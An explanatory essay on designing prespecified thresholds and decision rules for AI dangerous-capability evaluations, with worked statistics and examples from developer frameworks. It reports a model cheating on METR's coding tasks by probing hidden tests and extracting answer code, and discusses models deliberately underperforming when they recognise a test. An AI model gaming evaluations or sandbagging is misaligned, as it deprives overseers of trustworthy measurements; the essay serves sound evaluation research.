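# Prespecified thresholds and tiered decision rules for AI evaluation results

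## From a test score to a decision

A prespecified decision rule for AI evaluations states in writing which test results will lead to which conclusion or action, and is fixed before anyone has seen the results. AI developers use such rules, some more complete than others, when they test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. People then have to decide whether the test scores show that the model is dangerous, safe enough to release, or neither.

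*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines an evaluation roughly as a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. The main kinds are benchmarks, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked by computer, which a developer can run quickly on many models. In expert red-teaming, specialists in fields such as virology or hacking try to get dangerous help from the model, as a determined attacker would. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model while a control group attempts it with ordinary resources such as the internet. Uplift is how much better people do with the model, often given as a ratio. Benchmarks are cheap, but the Forum acknowledges that they often relate only indirectly to real-world harm. Uplift trials measure something closer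 to the harm itself, but they cost so much that a developer may not be able to run one for every model.

### Twelve tasks out of forty

Take an invented case. A developer sets a new model 40 hard hacking tasks, and the model solves 12. Is the model dangerous?

A score of 12 out of 40 doesn't show by itself how worrying the result is. If professionals solve 35 tasks, and last year's model solved 11 and has been on sale since without trouble, the score looks unremarkable. But if the developer is worried about programmers without security training, and they can't solve even one task on their own, then 30% is a large change in what they can do. An attacker who can try a thousand companies can also tolerate failing at 700 of them.

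Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model, meaning the account of who might do what harm with the model's help. They therefore recommend that, before anyone builds a test, the people who will act on the result say what decision it will inform (such as whether to release the model or restrict access to it) and whether the score alone will determine that decision or experts will interpret it first. Their example is a software developer at a piece of critical infrastructure who attacks the employer, and they set the threshold at a model whose code spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. Under a threshold like that, 12 out of 40 is an alarming score, but someone with a different worry could defend a threshold of 50%, which that score does not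 reach.

"Threshold" has two meanings here. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words in a developer's policy or a law, that calls for stronger safeguards. An evaluation threshold is a test score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets one capability threshold at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are evaluation thresholds for automated tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction between "Critical Capability Levels" and "alert thresholds", although Google can use expert assessments as well as scores to decide whether a model has reached an alert threshold.

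Google intends its alerts to go off before a model reaches the critical level. Mary Phuong, in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, describes tests with the same purpose and adds that they are "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified. A model can therefore exceed an evaluation threshold by a wide margin and still be below the capability threshold. A model can also reach the capability threshold without reaching the evaluation threshold, if the test misses the skill that matters.

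In the invented case, a model reaches the capability threshold if it enables a programmer with no security training to break into a well-run company's network. It reaches the evaluation threshold if it succeeds on at least 20% of tasks like these, or 8 out of 40.

Rule-out is the conclusion that a model lacks a capability, and rule-in is the conclusion that it has it. Failing to establish one does not establish the other, because much evidence can support only one of these conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum describes human expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If novices with the model still do far worse than experts at a key laboratory skill, an important obstacle remains. The Forum notes that this assumes people well below expert level pose no serious danger. Novices who do match the experts may still be unable to make a weapon, since other obstacles may remain.

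A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the best the model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it consists of prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

Some results fall in a grey zone between rule-out and rule-in, where they support neither. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. In response, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold.

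### What a complete rule contains

A rule that could deal with 12 out of 40 without an argument needs six parts:

1. An outcome, which is what the testers count. Here it is the number of tasks, out of 40, that the model solves with one attempt at each.
2. A threshold, here a success rate of 20%.
3. A treatment of uncertainty: how far from 20% the result must fall before anyone draws a conclusion, given that 40 tasks are a small sample.
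4. An order of outcomes. The testers will also note how long the model took and what the experts thought of its methods. The rule names the count as the primary outcome, the one that decides. Secondary outcomes support or qualify it, and exploratory outcomes only suggest new questions.
5. An action for each result: release after a rule-out, stronger safeguards after a rule-in, more testing by a stated date in the grey zone.
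6. A procedure for changes, which settles who may amend the rule, until when, and where they record it.

Published policies cover these parts unevenly. OpenAI has thresholds and actions, and its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for "deep dive" research. But the finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two honest groups could look at the same scores and disagree. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that experts will agree on once the results are in, and they would much rather have experts argue about it while the test is still being designed.

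The procedure for changing thresholds matters because it can let a company change a threshold after seeing the result. Under Google's framework, the company may update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be sensible for an early-warning threshold. On 18 August 2026, while the verdict on Astra was still open, OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

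### Chance, and two ways of being wrong

The treatment of uncertainty takes a little statistics. Think of the 40 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. The model has some true success rate on the whole pool, which nobody observes, and a different draw might have given 9 or 15 instead of 12. (Real tasks often resemble one another, in which case the figures below make the test look more precise than it is.)

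A null hypothesis is a claim that the analyst assumes for the sake of argument, to see how badly the data fit it. Let it be that the capability is absent, meaning that the true rate is no higher than 20%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Taking the null at its limit, a rate of exactly 20%, the sum runs over every count k from 12 to 40:

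P(12 or more) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(40−k) ≈ 0.09

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 40. A model exactly at the threshold would solve 12 or more in about 9 of every 100 such tests. The calculation assumes a rate of 20%, so it can't give the probability that this assumption is true, and the 9% is not the chance that the capability is absent. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Twelve solved tasks don't meet that standard, but thirteen would have (p ≈ 0.04).

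A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty as a range of plausible true rates. For 12 out of 40, a standard approximation gives a range of about 18% to 45%. If the testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes the 20% threshold, so the model's true rate may be at or slightly below it. The interval also includes 40%, so the true rate could be twice the threshold.

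The developer can make two errors: a false alarm, which is declaring a capability present when it is absent, and a false clearance, which is declaring it absent when it is present. Suppose the developer declares the capability present at 13 or more solved tasks and absent otherwise. When the capability is absent, the test raises a false alarm at most about 4% of the time. But the test can have low power, which is the probability of detecting a capability that is present. A model with a true rate of 30%, well past the threshold, solves at least 13 tasks only 42% of the time, so the developer would clear it more often than not. At a true rate of 40%, power rises to 87%.

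Statisticians call it a type I error to reject a null hypothesis that is true, and a type II error to keep one that is false. By custom they cap type I errors at 5% and let the type II rate depend on the size of the sample. Which of the two is the false clearance? That depends entirely on the choice of null. With "the capability is absent" as the null, the type I error is the false alarm, and the 5% cap protects the model's release. Now turn it round and take as the null that the capability is present, with a true rate of 20% or more. The type I error becomes the false clearance, and the developer has to bring evidence of absence. With 40 tasks, that means a model that solves 3 or fewer. (A model at exactly 20% does that in about 3% of tests; it solves 4 or fewer in nearly 8%, which is over the cap.)

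The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing, which is a reason to cap false clearances. Gekker and colleagues add that an overly strict test holds back useful models, and that people who have seen it raise false alarms may ignore it when a danger is real. Under the strict rule here, a model with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold, would be cleared only 42% of the time.

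If a developer uses both tests, 3 or fewer solved tasks is a rule-out, 13 or more is a rule-in, and 4 to 12 is the grey zone. The invented model's score is at the top of the grey zone. That zone is uncomfortably wide, and more tasks would narrow it.

### Why the rule comes first

All of these probabilities depend on the assumption that the analysts would have done the same analysis whatever the results had been. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this assumption often fails among researchers who never meant to cheat.

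Their argument depends on a distinction between two procedures. In the first, the researcher settles all the choices φ (which cases to drop, which groups to compare) beforehand and then computes a single test on the data y, written T(y; φ). In the second, the researcher also computes a single test, but makes the choices in light of the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). The two feel alike to the researcher, who in both cases ran one analysis and had a good reason for every step. With different data, though, other choices would have seemed just as reasonable, and each could also have produced a significant result, so the 5% false-positive rate no longer holds. Gelman and Loken point to two studies, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, of how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. The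 other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each found a significant result with its own choice of days.

The forty hacking tasks have forks of this sort too. Suppose an analyst finds that four of the unsolved tasks ran on a broken server, so no model could have solved them. Without those tasks, the score becomes 12 out of 36, the p-value falls to about 0.04, and the model crosses into rule-in. Another analyst finds that the answers to three of the solved tasks were on the internet and had probably got into the model's training data. Without those tasks, the score becomes 9 out of 37, or 24%, not much above the threshold. Both exclusions are fair, but a worried analyst is more likely to look for broken servers, and one who is keen to ship is more likely to look for leaks. A rule that fixed the grounds for dropping a task in advance, and required testers to check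 all 40 before scoring, would have kept these motives from influencing which tasks were dropped.

Gelman and Loken accept the objection that researchers ought to report what they found, including what they didn't expect. But the researcher then has to give up the p-value's guarantee and treat the finding as exploratory. They also grant that forking paths do little damage when effects are large and measurements are precise. The order of events matters most when the score is close to the threshold. If the model had solved 38 of the 40 tasks, no defensible choice about servers or leaks would have brought its score near 20%.

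Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. But OpenAI also earns its money from the models. Outside evaluators have interests too. Gekker and colleagues work at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. In Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, the firm says it builds evaluations for governments and AI organisations, so it may depend for business on the companies whose models it helps to test.

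The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from the people who develop it. This weakens the motive to interpret results favorably, but it doesn't address forking paths, which affect disinterested analysts too. Fixing the decision rule beforehand addresses forking paths but only partly addresses the motive. A developer can still choose a lenient threshold, though it must do so before seeing the scores. If it also preregisters the rule by depositing a dated copy, outsiders can verify that the rule was set before the scores were in.

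Clinical researchers adopted prespecification for the same reasons. A trial may measure dozens of outcomes, and researchers could afterwards call any of them the main one. The company funding the trial also often hopes to sell the drug.

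## Fixing what is counted before the test is run

In the invented case, the model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the verdict depended entirely on that count. Testers can only arrive at 12 if they agree on what counts as a solution. Suppose the model got one of its answers by breaking into the marking software instead of the target network. One tester might call that a success because it is still a break-in, another might call it a failure, and a third might exclude the run. If they settle the question after seeing the scores, they can reach opposite verdicts from the same runs.

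### Three estimates from the same runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates its "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

Sol cheated, and METR detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol hid code in some of its trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would decide its mark. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon under three scoring rules:

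| Treatment of a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. If a developer had set a threshold at 60 hours, METR's standard rule would have given a rule-out, because the whole interval lies below 60. Counting the cheating as success would have pointed to a rule-in. Dropping the cheating runs would have left Sol in the grey zone, with an interval from under two working days to more than five working years.

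Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Dropping the suspect runs left METR with no data on those tasks, so it was not a neutral choice.

METR had set a rule in advance, but it still didn't consider 11.3 hours or either of the other figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgment on the totality of the evidence, some of which came from the company whose model was being tested. A fuller rule would also have specified how much cheating would invalidate the result and what evidence to use instead.

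### Answer formats and scoring methods

Testers can also change a score substantially without any cheating by the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps, tools or copies of itself. Gringras preregistered the study and, after exclusions, scored 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, so the study applies to tests of hacking or weapons skills only by analogy.

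In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Gringras froze this design before collecting the 4,400 responses but didn't preregister it. The models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of the multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of the open-ended ones. Scores were also higher in the open-ended version on bias questions (99.2%, up from 94.3%) and misconceptions (85.0%, up from 79.3%), but lower on a test of general knowledge (76.2%, down from 85.4%). The model that resisted sycophancy most often was GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one.

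These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points can't be attributed to the question format alone, because the marking also differed. A program read off the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another AI model judged the open-ended answers. This hardly matters for a decision rule, which has to specify both the format and the marking method. A developer who required a 50% resistance rate would have failed these five models as a group on one version and passed them on the other.

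The marking method can also create findings. In the main study, Gringras used an AI judge to decide whether a model had refused a request, and compared its verdicts with those of a keyword-matching program. The two agreed only modestly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With the keyword program, four of five exploratory findings would have come out differently. For example, one model's refusals appeared to soften by 14 points under the keyword program, but moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. The measured rate of information leaks in intermediate steps was 39.3% with the keyword program and 4.4% with the judge. Only a drop in needless refusals was similar under both.

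Gringras had preregistered the AI judge but used keyword scoring in an earlier version of the paper, then went back to the plan. Preregistration made the departure detectable but didn't prevent it.

Scoring multiple-choice answers requires a rule for identifying the chosen letter. Llama 4 tended to reason at length and mention several options before settling on one. When Gringras counted the last option it named instead of the first, its score on the bias questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial agent software, a scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for a choice of option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which fell to 15 points once Gringras fixed the bug. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers. Rerunning the analysis under hundreds of alternative choices had not revealed it. A written rule would have caught it only if it required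 someone to read a sample of raw answers before computing any score.

### Average score or best attempt

A model can give a different answer each time it attempts a task, so a rule also has to fix the number of attempts and how to combine their scores. Testers can average the scores or count only the best of k attempts, and the two results can be very different.

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

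1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, that comes to about 0.83. If our invented model had a 30% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, it would solve 12 on average with one attempt each and about 33 with five. If it instead solved the same 12 tasks every time and never the others, it would score 12 with either one attempt or five, so we can't tell the two cases apart from a single-attempt score of 12.

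Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's tests of the model, includes both figures for one test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had written questions about the unusual biological knowledge that goes into engineering harmless organisms, as a weak stand-in for work on new bioweapons. Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45. When Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question, the score was 0.81. (That it didn't get closer to 1 suggests that some questions were beyond the model however often it tried.)

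Anthropic considers the mean more faithful to the threat because an attacker with 30 answers couldn't tell which were correct. It also treated a score on a par with its previous model's average of 0.41 as weak evidence for a rule-out, and 0.45 fitted that description. The argument about attackers is good but probably too strong, because someone with some training could discard the worst of the 30 answers and would then get a score between 0.45 and 0.81. Anthropic gives this argument next to the scores rather than where it states the test's threshold, so a reader can't tell whether it chose the mean before seeing the scores.

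In the same card, Anthropic used the best of several attempts for two tests of long virology tasks. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of them, reported as a "max of 5". Anthropic had set a rule-out mark at 50% and a rule-in mark at 80% for these tests, but didn't specify in the threshold whether they applied to the average or the best attempt. The average of the five attempts could easily have been below 0.80.

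The choice between the best-of-k score and the average should depend on whether the attacker can tell which attempts worked and how much a failure sets them back. A hacker knows at once whether an exploit worked and can discard the ones that didn't, so the best of k is the right measure if nobody notices the failures. The rule should then set k to the number of attempts such an attacker could make. Someone following a laboratory protocol may need months to find out that it was wrong, so for that threat the average better reflects how much the model helps.

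### Borrowing the estimand from clinical trials

Researchers running drug trials have long had to deal with patients who stop taking the drug, switch to another or die before the final measurement. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, calls for researchers to define an estimand before the trial begins. The estimand is a precise description of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. It is separate from the estimator, which is the method of calculation, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number.

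An estimand has five attributes. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, applies them to AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. In evaluation terms they look roughly like this:

| Attribute | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients to whom the result should apply | The tasks, and the larger pool they represent |
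| Treatment | The drug and dose, and what the control group receives | The model version with its prompts, tools and budget |
| Variable | What doctors measure in each patient | What testers record for each run |
| Summary | A comparison of averages between the groups | The share of tasks solved, on average or at best of k |
| Intercurrent events | A patient stops the drug or adds another | The model refuses, cheats or runs out of tokens |

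Most capability tests have no control group, but ICH also extends its principles to single-group trials. Zhang adds that evaluators have to fix the unit of analysis (a task, or a task with a particular random seed) and the number of runs per task, since a single run gives only a very imprecise estimate of what a model does on that task.

Treatment is the easiest attribute for developers to leave vague, because "the model" seems to describe it well enough. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4 from different points in its training, including "helpful-only" versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did best in different domains, and Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores of all of them. On one of the virology tests, the final, safety-trained models did better than the helpful-only versions, which might have been expected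 to set the upper limit.

The scaffold is also part of the treatment. One scaffold in Gringras's study splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, usually losing the multiple-choice options in the process. It lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points. On the same sycophancy questions, it made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, so a result from one combination of model and scaffold is a poor guide to another.

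Budgets should also be fixed in advance. Zhang describes a study of web-browsing agents in which the gain from an added component could disappear once the plain agent was given a simplified view of each page and 15 steps instead of 10. Elicitation needs limits too, because testers improve their prompts by looking at where the model failed. If they do this on the scored tasks, they can stop once they get a score they like. A rule can prevent this by requiring them to use separate practice tasks and to freeze the setup after a fixed amount of time.

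Averaging several benchmarks into one safety score can also hide differences. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be, meaning how far the differences between models would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Five models are too few to tell whether the score is worthless or quite good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on it.

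### When something interrupts the measurement

Intercurrent events are the attribute with no obvious counterpart in ordinary benchmark scoring. ICH defines them as events after the start of treatment that affect how to interpret a measurement or whether it exists. It doesn't regard them as flaws, since patients outside trials stop taking their drugs too. How researchers handle these events depends on the question they want to answer. They can use the measurement whether or not the event occurred, which is a "treatment policy" strategy, or ask what the measurement would have been without the event, which is a "hypothetical" strategy.

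METR's three figures for Sol measure different things. The estimate of over 270 hours covers tasks that Sol can get marked as complete by any means. The 11.3-hour estimate covers tasks that it completes by permitted means, given its tendency to cheat. The 71-hour estimate would be a good measure of how Sol would have done without cheating only if Sol had cheated on a representative mix of tasks, which it didn't.

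Developers have to choose between the two strategies when a model refuses. If the test is meant to show whether the product will help a criminal today, a refusal should count as a failure to help. If it is meant to show what the model can do, refusals hide its ability, and the developer needs a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its guardrails. In one of the virology tests, Anthropic used a helpful-only model for a part that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the same family as Opus 4, had refused to do.

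How to count cheating depends on the capability being tested. A model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do a week of programming, so METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring a time horizon. The rule is less suitable for a hacking test, because breaking into the test environment is itself hacking, and counting it as failure could contribute to wrongly clearing the model. Testers can record such runs separately and limit how many are allowed when ruling out a capability. They should also fix the instructions in advance, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

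Crashes are harder to classify. Zhang lists infrastructure failures among the intercurrent events, but ICH would treat a patient who withdraws from a trial as missing data. A broken server seems closer to that, because the model would have produced a result but the testers failed to observe it. The natural remedy is then to rerun the task. If the model caused the crash, say by filling up the disk, the crash is part of its performance. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), a study that follows agents over many tasks, specifies in its protocol that if a technical fault stops an agent, its record ends at the last task it completed.

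Models also run out of tokens, the word fragments in which they read and write, and may then leave no readable answer. Gringras planned a limit of 2,048 tokens for answers through scaffolds, but a configuration error cut it to 1,024, according to the study's log of deviations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro left 3.4% of its answers unreadable in one scaffold, compared with 1.0% without it. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe made that scaffold look harmful, with a loss of 1.6 points, while excluding them produced a gain of 0.6 points. In a capability test, running out of tokens can fairly count as failure if the token limit is at least as high as a real attacker's.

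No scoring rule can correct for deliberate underperformance, in which a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Rescoring the same runs can't show what the model would have scored if it had tried. METR noticed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation, which is a reason for testers to read a model's reasoning as well as its answers. If they find signs of holding back, a low score no longer supports a rule-out, but a high score is still evidence for a rule-in because a model can't fake skills it lacks by doing badly.

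Testers should count these events however the rule treats them. The ICH guideline for the pharmaceutical industry requires trial reports to give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each group, according to ECA's summary, *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*. METR's post on Sol ranks the model's cheating rate above those of other public models but gives no figure.

### A definition for the forty hacking tasks

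For the invented test, the feared attacker is a programmer without security training who targets many companies and gets one serious attempt at each, because a failed break-in usually alerts the defenders. That argues for single attempts. A full definition of the outcome could read as follows:

- Population: 40 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 400 simulated company networks. Professionals have checked that all 40 are solvable on the servers used for the test. Nobody may remove a task after the first run.
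- Treatment: the release candidate in one named agent program, with a command line, standard hacking tools and 2 million tokens per task. Testers have 80 hours to improve the prompt and tools on ten practice tasks, and then freeze both. The prompt forbids any contact with the marking software.
- Variable: whether the model retrieves a secret file from the target machine by way of the target network. A program checks the file, and two reviewers who don't know the running total read the log of every apparent success.
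- Summary: the number of tasks solved out of 40, with one attempt at each.
- Refusal: testers give the task to the helpful-only version and use that result.
- Cheating: the task counts as unsolved and goes on a separate list. With more than four tasks on the list, the test can't support a rule-out.
- Server fault: testers restart the task from the beginning, at most twice. If there is still no result, the task counts as solved when they test for a rule-out and as unsolved when they test for a rule-in.
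- Token limit reached, or a crash that the model caused: unsolved.
- Signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning, if both reviewers agree on them: the result can support a rule-in but not a rule-out.

On the first pass, say, the model solves 9 tasks, cheats on 3, refuses 4, loses 2 to server faults and fails the other 22. The helpful-only version solves 2 of the 4 refused tasks, and restarting the runs lost to server faults adds 1 more. The count is 12, at the top of the grey zone. If the testers had waited until now to decide about cheating and then counted those 3 runs as successes, the count would be 15 and the verdict would be a rule-in.

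## Choosing the threshold and the number compared with it

The invented model's count is now well defined, but nothing so far justifies the 20% threshold. Solving 12 of 40 tasks would be a clear rule-in with a threshold of 10% and a clear rule-out with a threshold of 50%. Developers usually take thresholds from human baselines, fixed pass rates, risk estimates or expert judgment, and Anthropic used all four when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That model is now old, and Anthropic has since moved to other capability levels (it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having a level it calls "CB-1"). But the Opus 4 system card is still a good example because Anthropic printed many of the thresholds next to the scores.

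### Where thresholds come from

For a virology test by SecureBio, Anthropic counted the threshold as reached if a well-elicited model scored at least 22.1%, the average for human experts. That bar is higher than it looks because, as Ho and Berg (2025) of the research organisation Epoch AI point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the experts had internet access and answered only questions from their own sub-areas. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released with its ordinary safeguards, had also beaten the baseline, so beating it no longer distinguished a worrying model from one already on sale.

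A human baseline also depends on who the humans are. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and people with general science degrees, relevant degrees and relevant doctorates answered them. Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating the doctorate-holders on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of 33. Opus 4 did so on 17. Anthropic considers the marking unreliable because people do it by hand, and its count for Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 17 in one card to 18 in the next. A one-question error doesn't change the conclusion for Opus 4, which was ten questions short of the threshold.

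For software engineering, Anthropic set the threshold at a pass rate above 50% on 42 programming problems, averaged over ten runs. It chose 50% because it defined the capability as reliably completing a majority of tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems on average, or 40%. Anthropic had picked problems that take a person more than one hour, so some were probably easier than the tasks in the definition. Missing the threshold on easier problems is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but reaching it would have been weaker evidence that the model has it.

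In Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, testers plot a model's success rate against task difficulty and find the difficulty at which it falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 90% of beginners' tasks, 40% of intermediate ones and 10% of professional ones. A preset rate of 10% puts it at professional level, but a rate of 50% puts it below intermediate level. Choosing the rate requires a judgment about how often an attacker can tolerate failure. Irregular adds that threat modelling is still needed to determine which level is dangerous.

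Experts can also set two thresholds instead of one. For six computational biology tasks related to pathogens, Anthropic's partners chose a lower bound, for ruling out concern, and an upper bound. Every model scored clearly below the lower bound on four tasks, but on another, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 were above it. Anthropic doesn't state what share would have been too high. It found that models could get very high scores on some tasks by looking up published results, and it concluded that both models were still far from the level of concern. That may be right, but testers are more likely to look for such explanations when a score is uncomfortably high.

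When testers have none of these, they may compare a model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did on the creative biology questions. But Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect" from such comparisons. If a rule allows gains of up to 5 points over the previous model and every new model gains 4, the rule never triggers, however dangerous the models become.

Gekker and colleagues want a reason why reaching the threshold makes the threat more likely. The virology baseline is rather weak by that standard, since no attack becomes possible at 22.1% that was impossible at 20%. But it is easy to measure and hard to dispute afterwards, which they also ask for. An estimate of risk is closer to what people care about, but experts are more likely to disagree about it.

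### What each mistake costs

None of these sources takes into account how bad it would be to get the verdict wrong. Let p be the probability, after all the tests, that the model is dangerous. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the loss from leaving them off a dangerous model, less what they would have cost. The expected costs are:

With safeguards: (1 − p) × C

Without safeguards: p × L

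Safeguards are the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the developer should apply safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. It would then apply them to many models that are probably harmless. The threshold falls to 1% if L is 99 times C, and rises to 50% if L and C are equal.

The threshold also depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a dangerous model does harm worth 20C, and the safeguards prevent all of it at a cost of C, so L is 19C. If they prevented only half of the harm, L would be 10C minus C, or 9C, and the threshold would rise to 10%. A developer with poor safeguards therefore has less reason to use them and more reason to build better ones or hold the model back.

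To use the rule, a developer has to get from a test score to p. A p-value won't do, because it starts from the assumption that one of the two answers is true. Suppose, much too simply, that the invented model either solves 10% of hacking tasks and is harmless, or solves 30% and is dangerous. If it solves k of the 40 tasks, then

odds of danger after the test = odds before × 3^k × (7/9)^(40−k)

Suppose the developer put the chance of danger at 20% before the test. Six solved tasks would lower it to about 3% and seven to 12%, so with a threshold of 5% the safeguards start at seven solved tasks. If L equalled C, they would start at nine. They would also start at nine if L were 19C and the developer had put the initial chance of danger at 2%, so the starting probability can matter as much as the ratio of L to C. The two significance tests left every count from 4 to 12 in a grey zone. The cost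 rule gives an action for each of those counts, but it requires the developer to commit to a starting probability.

### Who decides how large the loss is

C is the easier number to estimate. When Anthropic put its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards on Opus 4, C included extra computing, some wrongly blocked questions from legitimate users and, according to Anthropic, more than 100 security controls. Anthropic expected the extra computing to be moderate, and according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, implementing the ASL-3 standard as a whole proved feasible.

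L depends on how many people would try to cause a catastrophe, how much the model would improve their chances, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate these quantities. Anthropic isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and relies on a probabilistic model. The company adds in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that its staff debate the size of the risk and even whether they can estimate it meaningfully.

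A developer also has a reason to choose a low L, because it bears much of C while other people would suffer most of L. If the true loss is 19C but the developer counts only a tenth of it, it will act only when the probability of danger exceeds 34%, instead of 5%.

Most experts surveyed don't want companies to make this choice alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest average of all 98, −1.43. Respondents also disagreed, though less strongly, that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

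Respondents agreed much less about how to justify a particular threshold. Those outside the private sector tended to favour deriving capability thresholds from levels of unacceptable risk (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral on average (−0.08). Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges. The survey took place in late 2024, fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and nobody asked them whether thresholds are a good idea. The survey is good evidence that experts want several parties involved, but it doesn't help in choosing the value of L.

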